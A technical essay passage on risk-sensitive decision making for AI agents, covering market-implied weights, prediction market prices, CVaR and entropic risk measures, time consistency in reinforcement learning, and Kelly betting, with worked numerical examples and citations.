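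Andrews and Farboodi measured US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of growth or thought extinction or extreme abundance less likely. But Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, dispute that falling yields mean lower growth forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi also describe related work in which good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer, which would also lower yields. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose after releases of models that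 anyone could download and fell after releases of closed ones. Nobody can yet infer the probability of extinction from these changes in yields.

Even a perfectly reliable interest rate would give an agent the wrong incentive. As extinction became more likely, the agent would discount the future more heavily and invest less in it, rather than try harder to prevent extinction. Suppose a programme costing 1 would remove the 10% extinction risk in the example. The programme pays nothing in a rise or a fall, and extinction has no weight, so an agent that keeps the weights fixed values the programme at −1. To value it correctly, the agent needs its own estimate of the risk and an explicit value for people's survival.

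### Prediction market prices as probabilities

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. People often read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability, but the price is a market weight. In an example from the online essay *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets*, an England supporter has $10 and logarithmic utility. An England win is worth as much to the supporter as gaining $10, and a defeat is as bad as losing $8. The supporter thinks each result has a probability of 50%. A dollar is worth ten times as much to the supporter after a defeat as after a win, so the supporter would pay up to 91 cents per $1 of payout for a small first contract on an England defeat.

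In a large market, this would hardly affect the price, because plenty of people with no interest in football would sell the contract for slightly more than 50 cents. Prices of sports contracts are therefore usually close to bettors' probabilities. The gap between price and probability can persist in contracts on a recession or high inflation, because these hurt almost everyone and few people want to sell the insurance. The gap also changes over time, so an agent cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

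Market prices contain almost no information about the probability of extinction. In the example with a 10% risk, a contract that pays $1 if humanity survives costs 90 cents. An ordinary bond that pays $1 also costs 90 cents, because nobody can collect on it after extinction either. Dividing the contract's price by the bond's gives an apparent survival probability of 100%.

Prices of contracts on events that could lead to a catastrophe have a similar bias. Suppose bettors think an AI system has a 50% chance of reaching some milestone, and that reaching it would bring a 40% chance of extinction before the contract pays. The contract's price, relative to a bond, is 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%. If the milestone would also make survivors so rich that a dollar was worth half as much to them, the price would be 23%. An agent that took either price as a forecast would underestimate the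 probability of reaching the milestone.

### Double counting and justified caution

Market weights already allow for risk aversion, so an agent that uses them and then subtracts a penalty for risk may count the same risk twice. Suppose a project costs 6 and has the same payoffs as the earlier option, so its mean payoff under Q is 6.67. If the agent deducts 2 for risk, it rejects the project, although the people it serves could have sold the payoff and kept 0.67.

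Extra caution makes sense for risks that the weights leave out. Market weights don't penalize an even chance of winning or losing $10,000 that is unrelated to the economy, because investors can spread such risks among many people. A family that must bear the whole gamble may reasonably want its agent to refuse it. An agent may also need a margin for errors in its estimates of the weights or of its action's effects. Caution about extinction has to be a separate term in the objective or a limit on what the agent may do, because market weights give extinction a weight of zero, and multiplying zero by any penalty leaves it at zero.

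A designer can test for double counting by using the agent's complete objective to value a small amount of a traded asset. If the result is below the market price, and the people the agent serves can trade the asset freely, the extra penalty repeats a deduction already included in that price.

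## Risk adjustments as changes of probability

An agent with accurate probabilities can still refuse a plan with a high mean if its designer gave it a curved utility function or a rule that counts bad outcomes more heavily. Either adjustment has much the same effect as changing the probabilities. Market weights are the same for every small investment, but a cautious agent's weights depend on the plan it is judging. The risky plan from earlier pays 20, 8 or −60 with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Its mean is 13, and the alternative is a sure 10.

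### Curved utility

One common family of utility functions has constant relative risk aversion. It applies to total wealth w:

u(w) = w^(1−η)/(1−η), or log w when η = 1.

A larger η means more caution. The agent's attitude to gambling a given fraction of its wealth is the same however wealthy it is, so a gamble of fixed size matters less to a richer agent. With logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, the risky plan leaves the agent with 120, 108 or 40. Its certainty equivalent is a gain of 10.6, so the agent takes it. With a wealth of 70, the certainty equivalent is only 7.8, and the agent refuses. With a wealth of 60, a disaster leaves nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent refuses however small the probability of disaster.

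The altered weights appear when the agent values a small change to the plan. As with state prices, each state's weight is proportional to P(s) · u′(w(s)). At a wealth of 100, the weights on the three states are 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. The plan's mean under these weights is 6.4, below its certainty equivalent of 10.6, because the weights apply only to the last small part of the gamble. An agent holding a tenth of the plan would put a weight of 0.054 on disaster.

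With the exponential (CARA) utility from the hedging example, u(x) = −e^(−λx), a sure gain of c multiplies every utility by e^(−λc). This leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, so the designer does not need to know the principal's wealth. The certainty equivalent is the entropic risk measure,

−(1/λ) log E[e^(−λX)].

The measure approaches the mean as λ approaches zero and the worst outcome as λ grows. At λ = 0.01 the risky plan is worth 11.1 and still beats the sure 10. Above about λ = 0.014 the sure 10 is better, and at λ = 0.05 the plan is worth −7.1. For small λ, the measure is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, but this approximation is poor when a disaster is possible. The plan's variance is 307, so at λ = 0.05 the approximation gives 5.3 instead of −7.1.

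λ also has units. If payoffs are in thousands of dollars, λ = 0.01 per thousand is the same attitude as λ = 0.00001 per dollar. An engineer who changes the units of the reward and leaves λ alone has changed the agent's attitude to risk.

### Weights that depend on rank

CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 30% of the risky plan's outcomes are the disaster and the poor state, so its CVaR at 30% is (0.05 × (−60) + 0.25 × 8)/0.30 = −3.3. At 10%, the disaster and the poor state have equal weight, so the CVaR is −26.

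CVaR weights an outcome by its rank among the plan's possible outcomes. Economists have studied rules of this kind since the 1980s as rank-dependent utility, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version called risk-weighted expected utility as a rational way to choose. Her formula starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements. With the risky plan, the agent is sure of at least −60, has a 95% chance of getting at least 68 more, and has a 70% chance of a further 12. A risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, adjusts these chances:

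u(−60) + r(0.95) · [u(8) − u(−60)] + r(0.70) · [u(20) − u(8)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A function below p, such as r(p) = p², discounts the improvements. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to the payoff, the plan is worth −60 + 0.9025 × 68 + 0.49 × 12 = 7.25, and the agent refuses it. The weights on the good, poor and disaster states are 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10. CVaR fits the same formula, with a risk function that is zero for any improvement whose probability is at most 1 − α.

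These rules differ from expected utility theory unless r(p) = p, and they can lead to different choices. An agent that uses CVaR at 50% is indifferent between getting nothing and a gamble with a 75% chance of winning 10 and a 25% chance of losing 10, since the worst half of the gamble averages zero. An expected-utility maximizer with the same indifference would value a coin toss between the two options the same as either one. The CVaR agent values the coin toss at −2.5, because the worst half now consists of a 12.5% chance of losing 10 and a 37.5% chance of getting nothing, with no wins to offset the loss.

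### Coherent risk measures

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have. If ρ(X) is the value of a payoff X and higher is better, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: a sure extra amount c raises the value by c, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
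- Positive homogeneity: doubling a gamble doubles its value, and in general ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for k > 0.
- Superadditivity: two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values, so ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

CVaR has all four properties, but value at risk, a simpler measure that banks have long used, does not. Value at risk at 5% is the outcome at the edge of the worst 5%. If a loan loses 60 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing, its value at risk is zero. Two such loans, if independent, have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so together their value at risk is −60. A bank that relied on this measure would treat spreading its money over two loans as risky, but not making either loan alone.

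Positive homogeneity is more open to dispute. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, note that risk may grow faster than the size of a position, and that this objection led researchers to a broader class of measures. These keep the first two properties and require only that a mixture of two positions be worth at least as much as the same mixture of their separate values. Writers who measure losses call them convex, and writers who measure gains call them concave.

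The entropic measure is in the broader class but is not coherent. At λ = 0.01, an agent prefers the risky plan to a sure 10, but if all the payoffs double, it values the plan at 16.5 and prefers a sure 20. This reversal seems reasonable if the agent's principal could survive a loss of 60 but not one of 120. Under a coherent measure, doubling the stakes never changes which option the agent prefers, so a designer who wants more caution at larger scales needs more than a coherent measure.

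Rank-based weights on payoffs give a coherent measure if they never increase from worse outcomes to better ones. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) explains that every such measure is an average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, the rule r(p) = p² averages CVaR over all levels from 0 to 100%, with more weight on higher levels.

### The lowest mean over a set of measures

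Coherent measures can also be written in a dual form. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) states that, for a finite number of states, every coherent measure has a set of probability measures such that the value of X is its lowest mean over the set. It is as if an opponent saw the plan and then picked the least favourable probabilities from the set.

For CVaR, the rule is that no state's probability may grow by a factor of more than 1/α:

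CVaR_α(X) = min E_Q[X] over all Q with Q(s) ≤ P(s)/α.

At 30%, the density can be at most 3.33. The opponent raises the probability of the disaster from 0.05 to 0.167 and that of the poor state from 0.25 to 0.833, the most the limit allows for each. These sum to 1, so the good state gets probability zero. The mean under these probabilities is 0.167 × (−60) + 0.833 × 8 = −3.3, as before.

For the entropic measure, the opponent may choose any reweighting of P but must pay for it:

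−(1/λ) log E[e^(−λX)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/λ) KL(Q‖P) }.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s) log(Q(s)/P(s)), is the relative entropy from the discussion of hedging and measures how quickly evidence would distinguish Q from P. Each observed case multiplies the odds of Q over P by the density Q(s)/P(s) of the state s that occurred. If Q is true, KL(Q‖P) is the average increase per case in the logarithm of those odds.

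At the minimizing Q, the derivative with respect to each Q(s) equals the same constant, because the probabilities must add up to one. This gives log(Q(s)/P(s)) = −λX(s) + constant, so Q(s) is proportional to P(s)e^(−λX(s)). At λ = 0.05, Q gives disaster a probability of 0.70. The mean under Q is −37.6, the divergence is 1.52, and the penalty is 1.52/0.05 = 30.5, for a total of −7.1. At λ = 0.01, the probability of disaster under Q is 0.10, the mean is 8.8, and the penalty is 2.3, for a total of 11.1.

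The opponent can also face a fixed limit on divergence instead of a penalty for it. Entropic value at risk at level α is the lowest mean under any Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ −log α. It is coherent, and when a disaster is rare it is much more cautious than CVaR at the same level, because it limits the average change in probability, not the change in any one state. At the 30% level, the opponent can raise the probability of disaster to 0.61.

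| Adjustment | Weights on good, poor, disaster | Value of risky plan | Choice | Expected utility? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 13 | Risky | Yes | Yes |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth 100 | 0.62, 0.25, 0.13 | 10.6 | Risky | Yes | No |
| Entropic, λ = 0.01 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.10 | 11.1 | Risky | Yes | No |
| Entropic, λ = 0.05 | 0.18, 0.12, 0.70 | −7.1 | Safe | Yes | No |
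| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 0.49, 0.41, 0.10 | 7.25 | Safe | No | Yes |
| CVaR at 30% | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | −3.3 | Safe | No | Yes |
| Entropic value at risk at 30% | 0.24, 0.15, 0.61 | −30.9 | Safe | No | Yes |

In the coherent rows, the value is simply the mean under the weights. In the others, it is higher than that mean.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

Another formula covers several of these measures and is easier to use in training. The economists' version of the story is that an agent facing an uncertain payoff X commits in advance to a sure amount b and then lives with the surplus or shortfall. The optimized certainty equivalent is the value of the best commitment:

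max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }.

The utility function u has value 0 and slope 1 at zero. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) lists the choices of u that give the familiar measures. An exponential u gives the entropic measure. For CVaR, a surplus adds nothing and each unit of shortfall subtracts 1/α. With the risky plan and α = 30%, the best commitment is 8. Only a disaster then causes a shortfall, which is 68, so the value is 8 − 0.05 × 68/0.30 = −3.3.

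The list also includes the mean minus half the variance, which gives the risky plan a value of 13 − 153.5 = −140.5. An agent that used this formula would accept a sure loss of 100 to avoid a plan that can never lose more than 60, which violates monotonicity. The optimized certainty equivalent avoids this by making u flat once the surplus exceeds 1, giving the plan a value of −50.5. The two formulas agree only for payoffs that never exceed their mean by more than 1.

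For a fixed b, the objective is an ordinary expected utility, so standard algorithms can train cautious agents. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis et al., 2025) does this by replacing each reward R with b − max(b − R, 0)/α, training the agent to maximize the mean of the new rewards, and adjusting b along the way. The method applies the risk measure to the rewards at individual steps, not to the return of a whole episode.

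### Caution as distrust of a model

The opponent in the dual form is imaginary, but it is reasonable to plan as if one existed because P may be wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent built a theory of decisions on this idea. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) considers a decision maker who has one model but suspects that the truth is another model close to it, as measured by relative entropy. It shows that three descriptions lead to the same decisions: the decision maker trusts the model and is more averse to risk, holds pessimistic beliefs of a particular form, or plans against an opponent who alters the model and incurs a penalty for each unit of relative entropy. In the notation used here, the penalty per unit is 1/λ.

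The distrust reading helps a designer choose λ. At λ = 0.01, the opponent's model of the risky plan has a divergence of 0.023 from P. If that model were true, the evidence would take about 130 cases to favour it over P by 20 to 1, so a modeller with a hundred past cases can't confidently rule it out. At λ = 0.05, the opponent's model predicts a disaster 70% of the time, so two cases would be enough on average. Any modeller with a modest record can dismiss that model, which makes λ = 0.05 far too high for this plan if doubt about P is the only reason for caution. It could still be a reasonable choice for someone who hates large losses. Hansen and colleagues cite earlier work that judged how much fear of error is plausible in financial markets by how hard it is to tell the models apart in this way.

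The two readings also differ in how λ should respond to evidence. If λ reflects distrust of a model, it should fall as the model's forecasts prove accurate, but if it reflects a dislike of losses, accurate forecasts are no reason to lower it. An engineer who sets λ without recording why will not know later whether to reduce it as evidence accumulates.

The pessimistic probabilities change with the option the agent is judging, so they are not its beliefs about how likely each outcome is. An agent with λ = 0.05 puts 70% on disaster when it judges the risky plan, but about 0.04% when it judges the earlier contract, which pays 100 in a disaster and nothing otherwise. It values that contract at 1.0. Anyone who inferred the agent's forecast from either decision would be badly misled.

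CVaR can be interpreted similarly. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) points out that ranking options by a coherent measure is the same as ranking them by their lowest mean over a set of priors, so someone who uses CVaR behaves like someone with a set of models. An option's mean under any prior in that set is at least its CVaR. In the first example, the adverse weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 had densities of at most 3, which is within CVaR's limit of 3.33, so the plan's mean under those weights, 4.4, had to be at least its CVaR of −3.3.

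But the guarantee covers only the mean. *Measuring Model Risk* warns that CVaR itself depends on a model, which may be wrong. If the adverse weights are the true probabilities, the worst 30% of outcomes average −26, not −3.3. A designer who cares about the worst 30% and also doubts P has to allow for both, for example by taking the lowest CVaR over a set of models. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* distinguishes doubt about which of several models is right from doubt about whether any of them is.

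The same link exists in reinforcement learning. In a robust decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable ones. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that applying a coherent risk measure at every step is equivalent to maximizing the mean return while an opponent alters the transition probabilities within the measure's set. For example, a robot that applies CVaR at 10% to each move plans as if a 2% chance of slipping could be anything up to 20%. Applying the measure once to the whole return also corresponds to a set of models, but a more complicated one.

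### Where reweighting breaks down

The entropic measure requires the average of e^(−λX) to be finite. If large losses become rarer more slowly than exponentially, as in many models of markets, insurance claims and natural disasters, that average is infinite for every positive λ, so the entropic value is minus infinity. Every plan exposed to such losses then gets the same value, so the agent cannot tell a slight exposure from a severe one. Cherrat and colleagues give the example of someone who has sold an option to buy a share and who, for part of the time, holds less than one share as cover. Under their price models, that person's entropic value is minus infinity.

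In a simulation, the problem is easy to miss because any finite sample has a finite average. The estimate depends on the largest loss in the sample, and it tends to get worse as the sample grows. CVaR is safer here because it needs only a finite mean.

CVaR ignores how good the best outcomes are. At 30%, the risky plan is worth −3.3 whether the good state pays 20 or 2,000, so an agent trained on CVaR alone has no reason to prefer the larger payoff. CVaR is also risk-neutral within the worst 30% of cases. A plan that lost 3.3 in all of those cases would have the same value as one that combined a payoff of 8 with occasional losses of 60. Averaging CVaR with the mean fixes the first problem and keeps the measure coherent. With equal weights, the risky plan is worth 4.8.

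More cautious objectives also need more data to estimate accurately. According to Cherrat and colleagues, an estimate based on CVaR is roughly as noisy as a plain average over a fraction α of the sample, so at α = 1% a million simulated episodes give about the same precision as a plain average over ten thousand. For the entropic measure, the reduction in effective sample size depends on the plan. With the risky plan, a hundred cases have an effective sample size of about 94 at λ = 0.01 but only 10 at λ = 0.05, because the rare disasters carry most of the weight. A sample of twenty cases has a 36% chance of containing no disasters, and an agent with λ = 0.05 would then value the plan at about 16 instead of −7.1.

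Mortensen and Talebi prove a harsher result for agents that apply CVaR at every step and must come close to the best policy in any environment of a given size. The number of samples these agents need grows with 1/α², so lowering α from 10% to 1% multiplies it by a hundred. No number of samples is enough for an agent that judges plans purely by their worst possible outcome. The proof compares an action that always leads to a reward with one that fails very rarely. The two actions have completely different worst outcomes, but if failures are rare enough, any given number of trials will probably look the same for both.

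No adjustment in the table can give weight to a state that P leaves out, because each one is a change of measure. If the modeller overlooked a state in which the risky plan loses 1,000, the values in the table stay the same, however large λ or small α is. Hansen and colleagues point out that their opponent, like any change of measure in a model with continuous fluctuations, can alter the drift but not the volatility. An agent that is robust in this sense therefore has no protection against a wrong volatility estimate.

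A robust decision process need not have this limit, because its designer can choose a set that includes transitions the original model rules out, though someone still has to think of them. The designer can also add the missing state to P, but the entropic measure is very sensitive to the exact probability. If the loss of 1,000 has a probability of one in a million, the risky plan's mean falls by only 0.001 and its CVaR at 30% by about 0.003. Its entropic value at λ = 0.01 falls from 11.1 to 8.7, and the agent switches to the safe plan. At one in ten million, the value is 10.8 and the agent keeps the risky plan. A modeller could not determine from any realistic record of past cases which of those two probabilities is right.

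## Risk over many steps

An agent that acts many times can apply a risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode (static risk), or at every step, to that step's reward plus the value of what follows (nested risk). Both give the same answer for the mean, but they differ for most cautious measures. An agent with a static measure may abandon its own plan halfway, and an agent with a nested measure may be far more cautious than its designer intended.

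### Working backwards

Most methods for finding a good policy start from the end of the episode. The Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, sets the value of a state to the best available mean of the next reward plus the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over actions a of E[r + V(s′)].

Nothing follows the last step, so the agent can compute the values at that step directly and then work backward one step at a time. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every state at every step, but the recursion evaluates only 400 combinations of state, action and step.

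The shortcut works because the mean of a total equals the average of its means in each possible next state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify two properties that an objective needs for the shortcut to work. The first, independence, requires that if one future is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of something else. The agent can then choose an action in one state without knowing what would have happened in the others. The second, translation, requires that adding the same guaranteed reward to two futures does not reverse their order, so the agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected. CVaR satisfies translation but not independence.

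Suppose an agent receives two independent rewards, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The worst half of the outcomes is all of the 0s and half of the 1s, so the static CVaR at 50% is 0.5. Under nested CVaR, the second reward alone is worth 0, because the worst half of its outcomes is 0. The first reward plus that value is again 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the whole episode is worth 0. With a hundred such rewards, the static CVaR is about 46 and the nested value is still 0.

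The gap arises because the imaginary opponent from the dual form can distort probabilities more under nested CVaR. Under static CVaR at 50%, the opponent can at most double the probability of any complete sequence of rewards. Under nested CVaR it can double a probability at every step, so it can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to 4 over two steps and by more than a million over twenty. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) notes that nested policies are often overly conservative and harder to interpret.

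Nested risk is easier to compute because it has a Bellman recursion with the risk measure in place of the mean. The best action then depends only on the current state. Luo and Delage use this recursion in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) to train agents on nested CVaR without a model of the environment. They average over the agent's own random choices instead of counting them as risk, since a risk-averse agent might otherwise explore less.

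But a nested value also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the agent learned both rewards at the same moment, their nested CVaR would be 0.5 instead of 0. The agent would give up as much as 0.5 in reward to avoid seeing the first reward early, even if it had no decision to make. Doubling the number of steps per second in a robot's controller can make the robot more cautious even if the risk level stays the same.

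### Plans that the agent abandons

A set of risk measures, one for each time, is time-consistent if an option X that will look at least as good as Y tomorrow, whatever happens in between, also looks at least as good as Y today. In symbols, if ρₜ₊₁(X) ≥ ρₜ₊₁(Y) in every state, then ρₜ(X) ≥ ρₜ(Y). Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre show in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) that this is equivalent to the recursion ρₜ(X) = ρₜ(ρₜ₊₁(X)), so every time-consistent measure is nested.

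Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, describe time consistency informally as never changing one's mind about relative risk in response to new information. The formal condition is weaker, since a time-consistent agent can prefer X today and Y tomorrow after bad news if it would still have preferred X after some other news.

Static CVaR violates even the weaker condition. The following example changes one number in a problem from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023). An agent reaches state A or state B with equal chance. In B it receives 100. In A it can stop and receive nothing, or take a gamble in which it gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4.

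| CVaR at 50% | Gamble in A | Stop in A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent knows which state it will reach | 40 | 0 |
| After it reaches A | −20 | 0 |

At the start, planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of losing 50 and an 80% chance of gaining 100, so the worst half of outcomes averages (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 100)/0.5 = 40. If the agent plans to stop instead, the worst half is all zeros. Once the agent is in A, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages −20, so an agent that recalculates will stop.

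A principal who approved the plan for its CVaR of 40 would therefore get a policy with a CVaR of 0. Someone could also exploit the agent, because it would pay up to 40 in advance to have the option of stopping removed and up to 20 in state A to get it back. A nested CVaR agent plans from the beginning to stop and does so, but it never considers the plan with the highest CVaR when measured at the start.

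### What time consistency allows

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that very few measures avoid these reversals. They consider law-invariant measures, which depend only on the distribution of the final outcome. They also require that adding a sure amount to the payoff raises the value by that amount, that higher payoffs never lower the value, and that any possible loss lowers the value of a plan that otherwise pays nothing. The only time-consistent measures that meet these conditions are the entropic ones, including the mean and the worst case as limits, and risk-seeking versions with negative λ. Beiglböck and colleagues show that the result holds with only two periods.

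The entropic measure works because an exponential turns sums into products. For independent rewards r₁ and r₂,

E[e^(−λ(r₁ + r₂))] = E[e^(−λr₁)] · E[e^(−λr₂)].

With λ = 1, each of the two 0-or-1 rewards is worth 0.38. Their total is worth 0.76, whether the agent evaluates it all at once or one step at a time.

Marthe and colleagues reach a parallel result for reinforcement learning without discounting. The only continuous objectives that the Bellman method can optimize exactly are the mean, exponential utility, and objectives that rank policies the same way as one of these. This is true even if the method keeps the whole distribution of future returns in every state.

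A designer has good reason to use the entropic measure if all of the theorem's conditions suit the task. But the theorem does not help to choose λ, and its conditions have consequences that a principal may dislike. One example involves a bet that wins 20 or loses 10 with equal chance, taken either once or a hundred times independently.

| Measure | One bet | A hundred bets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 500 |
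| Static CVaR at 50% | −10 | 381 |
| Nested CVaR at 50% | −10 | −1,000 |
| Entropic, λ = 0.1 | −3.6 | −355 |
| Entropic, λ = 0.01 | 3.9 | 388 |

The hundred bets lose money overall only about once in 2,300 tries. An entropic agent with λ = 0.1 still refuses them, because it values independent gambles by adding up their separate values. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a single bet with these proportions but said he would accept a hundred. Samuelson showed that these choices are inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the hundred bets. Many principals would still choose as the colleague did, and static CVaR leads to the same choices.

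Each condition is also open to question. Beiglböck and colleagues point out that ordinary law invariance does not account for when people learn the outcome. If a measure may also depend on that timing, nested CVaR and many other nested measures are allowed. Kupper and Schachermayer show that without the condition on sure amounts, the certainty equivalent of any increasing, continuous utility function is time-consistent. An agent with logarithmic utility of final wealth therefore keeps to its plans, but it has to know its current wealth to choose an action.

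An agent that maximizes the entropic value of a discounted return becomes less cautious over time, because it must use a coefficient of λγʰ at step h. With γ = 0.99, the coefficient falls to 37% of its original value after a hundred steps, so the agent may act differently in the same state. The designer can instead keep λ fixed and apply the entropic measure at every step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* proves that this recursive version has a best policy that does not change over time, although the agent then no longer maximizes the entropic value of its total return.

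The options narrow again if the risk comes from not knowing the environment's transition probabilities. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that apply a risk measure to their mean return across possible environments. Under conditions similar to Kupper and Schachermayer's, the Bellman method works only for the mean, the worst case and the best case.

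### Keeping a running total

A designer who wants static CVaR can keep the Bellman method by adding one number to the agent's state. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed how in 2011 by treating CVaR as an optimized certainty equivalent. The sure amount b that the agent commits to becomes a target for its return, and for a fixed target the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall. The added number is the part of the target that the agent has not yet reached, which starts at b and falls by the amount of each reward. The agent solves the enlarged problem backwards and then picks the best starting target.

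In the example with states A and B, the best target is 100. If the agent reaches A, stopping leaves it 100 short, while gambling leaves it 150 short with probability 0.4, or 60 short on average. It therefore gambles, as it planned. Keeping the original target prevents the reversal, although the gamble still has a CVaR of −20 when measured from A.

An agent that had already collected its 100 before reaching A would stop, because the gamble could only create a shortfall. The same agent can behave cautiously or recklessly in the same situation, depending on how much it has already collected. Safety tests of such an agent should therefore cover each situation with several different running totals.

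The agent needs to remember only the current state and the running total. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves this for static risk measures, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves it for a broad class of objectives based on the distribution of returns. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to learn from a fixed set of past records for any optimized certainty equivalent.

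A running total can take any value, so the enlarged problem takes a lot of computation to solve. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and three co-authors proposed tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. In their method, the imaginary opponent divides its extra weight among the possible next states. The agent applies CVaR in each state at a level that depends on that state's share.

Hau and colleagues confirm that this gives the right CVaR for a policy chosen in advance, but show that it can fail when the agent uses it to choose a policy. In their original example, B pays 10 instead of 100. Stopping in A then has a CVaR of 0 and gambling has −14, but the method gives 4, which no policy can achieve. This happens because the agent in the calculation picks its action after seeing how the opponent has divided the weight, whereas a real policy has to do well against the worst division for it. A finer grid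 of risk levels does not remove the error. Several later papers had relied on the method, including work on planning the movements of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues note that methods that keep a running total do not have this flaw.

### Rewards at every step

Bäuerle and Ott's construction has its own practical drawbacks. The agent gets no feedback until the end of the episode, when it learns how far it fell short. If the episode never ends, the reward is zero at every step. A table of zeros then satisfies the recursion, so the many algorithms that start from zeros learn nothing. The method converges to the right answer only from a restricted set of starting values.

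Muni and colleagues fix this by paying the agent at each step for the amount by which it reduces the shortfall. If x is the part of the target still to be reached and r is the reward, the payment is

max(x, 0) − max(x − r, 0).

With a target of 2 and three rewards of 1, the agent receives 1, 1 and 0. Without discounting, the amounts it receives add up to the starting shortfall minus the final shortfall, so maximizing their sum is the same as minimizing the final shortfall. With discounting, the agent also divides the remaining target by γ after each step.

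No payment is larger than the reward that caused it, so the values stay bounded. Muni and colleagues prove that the new Bellman update is a contraction, so each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.95 and any bounded starting values, a hundred rounds reduce that error to at most 0.6% of its original size.

The method was tested on a simulated robot crossing a grid. Each step carried a penalty of 1 and each crater a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes moved in an unintended direction. One algorithm was given the probabilities of each move, and the other, a form of Q-learning, learned from experience. Both used about 5,000 possible running totals. A single training run gave policies for every risk level, from α = 1% to the plain mean.

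As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and the worst returns improved. At low α, both algorithms had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The two algorithms agreed closely except when α was between about 50% and 60%. In that range, the robot switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route, and Q-learning's results varied more. These comparisons show that the method produces the intended caution, but they do not measure how much the extra feedback speeds up learning.

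The method has been shown to work only on small problems, where the agent can store a value for every state. Its accuracy guarantee weakens as α falls. With γ = 0.95 and α = 1%, the guarantee allows an error of up to 1,900 times the spacing between running totals. In the experiments, however, the upper and lower estimates moved closer together on finer grids.

### Bets that compound

The rewards discussed so far are added across steps, but changes in wealth often multiply. Suppose each round of a bet multiplies the stake by 1.6 or 0.5 with equal chance. The mean factor is 1.05, but one win and one loss together multiply the stake by 0.8, so the typical factor per round is √0.8 ≈ 0.89. Someone who starts with $100 and stakes everything in each of 100 rounds has a mean final wealth of about $13,150 and a median of about 0.14 cents.

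More than 90% of that mean comes from sequences with at least 70 wins, which happen about 4 times in 100,000. A designer who simulated 1,000 sequences would probably see none of these, and the simulated average would usually be far below the true mean.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake in order to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term per round, so by the law of large numbers its average per round approaches the expected logarithm of the growth factor. A Kelly bettor therefore stakes the fraction f that maximizes

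½ log(1 + 0.6f) + ½ log(1 − 0.5f),

which is 1/6 here.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | $152 | $137 | 76% |
| 1/6 (Kelly) | $229 | $151 | 69% |
| 1/3 | $522 | $100 | 46% |
| Everything | $13,150 | $0.0014 | 2.8% |

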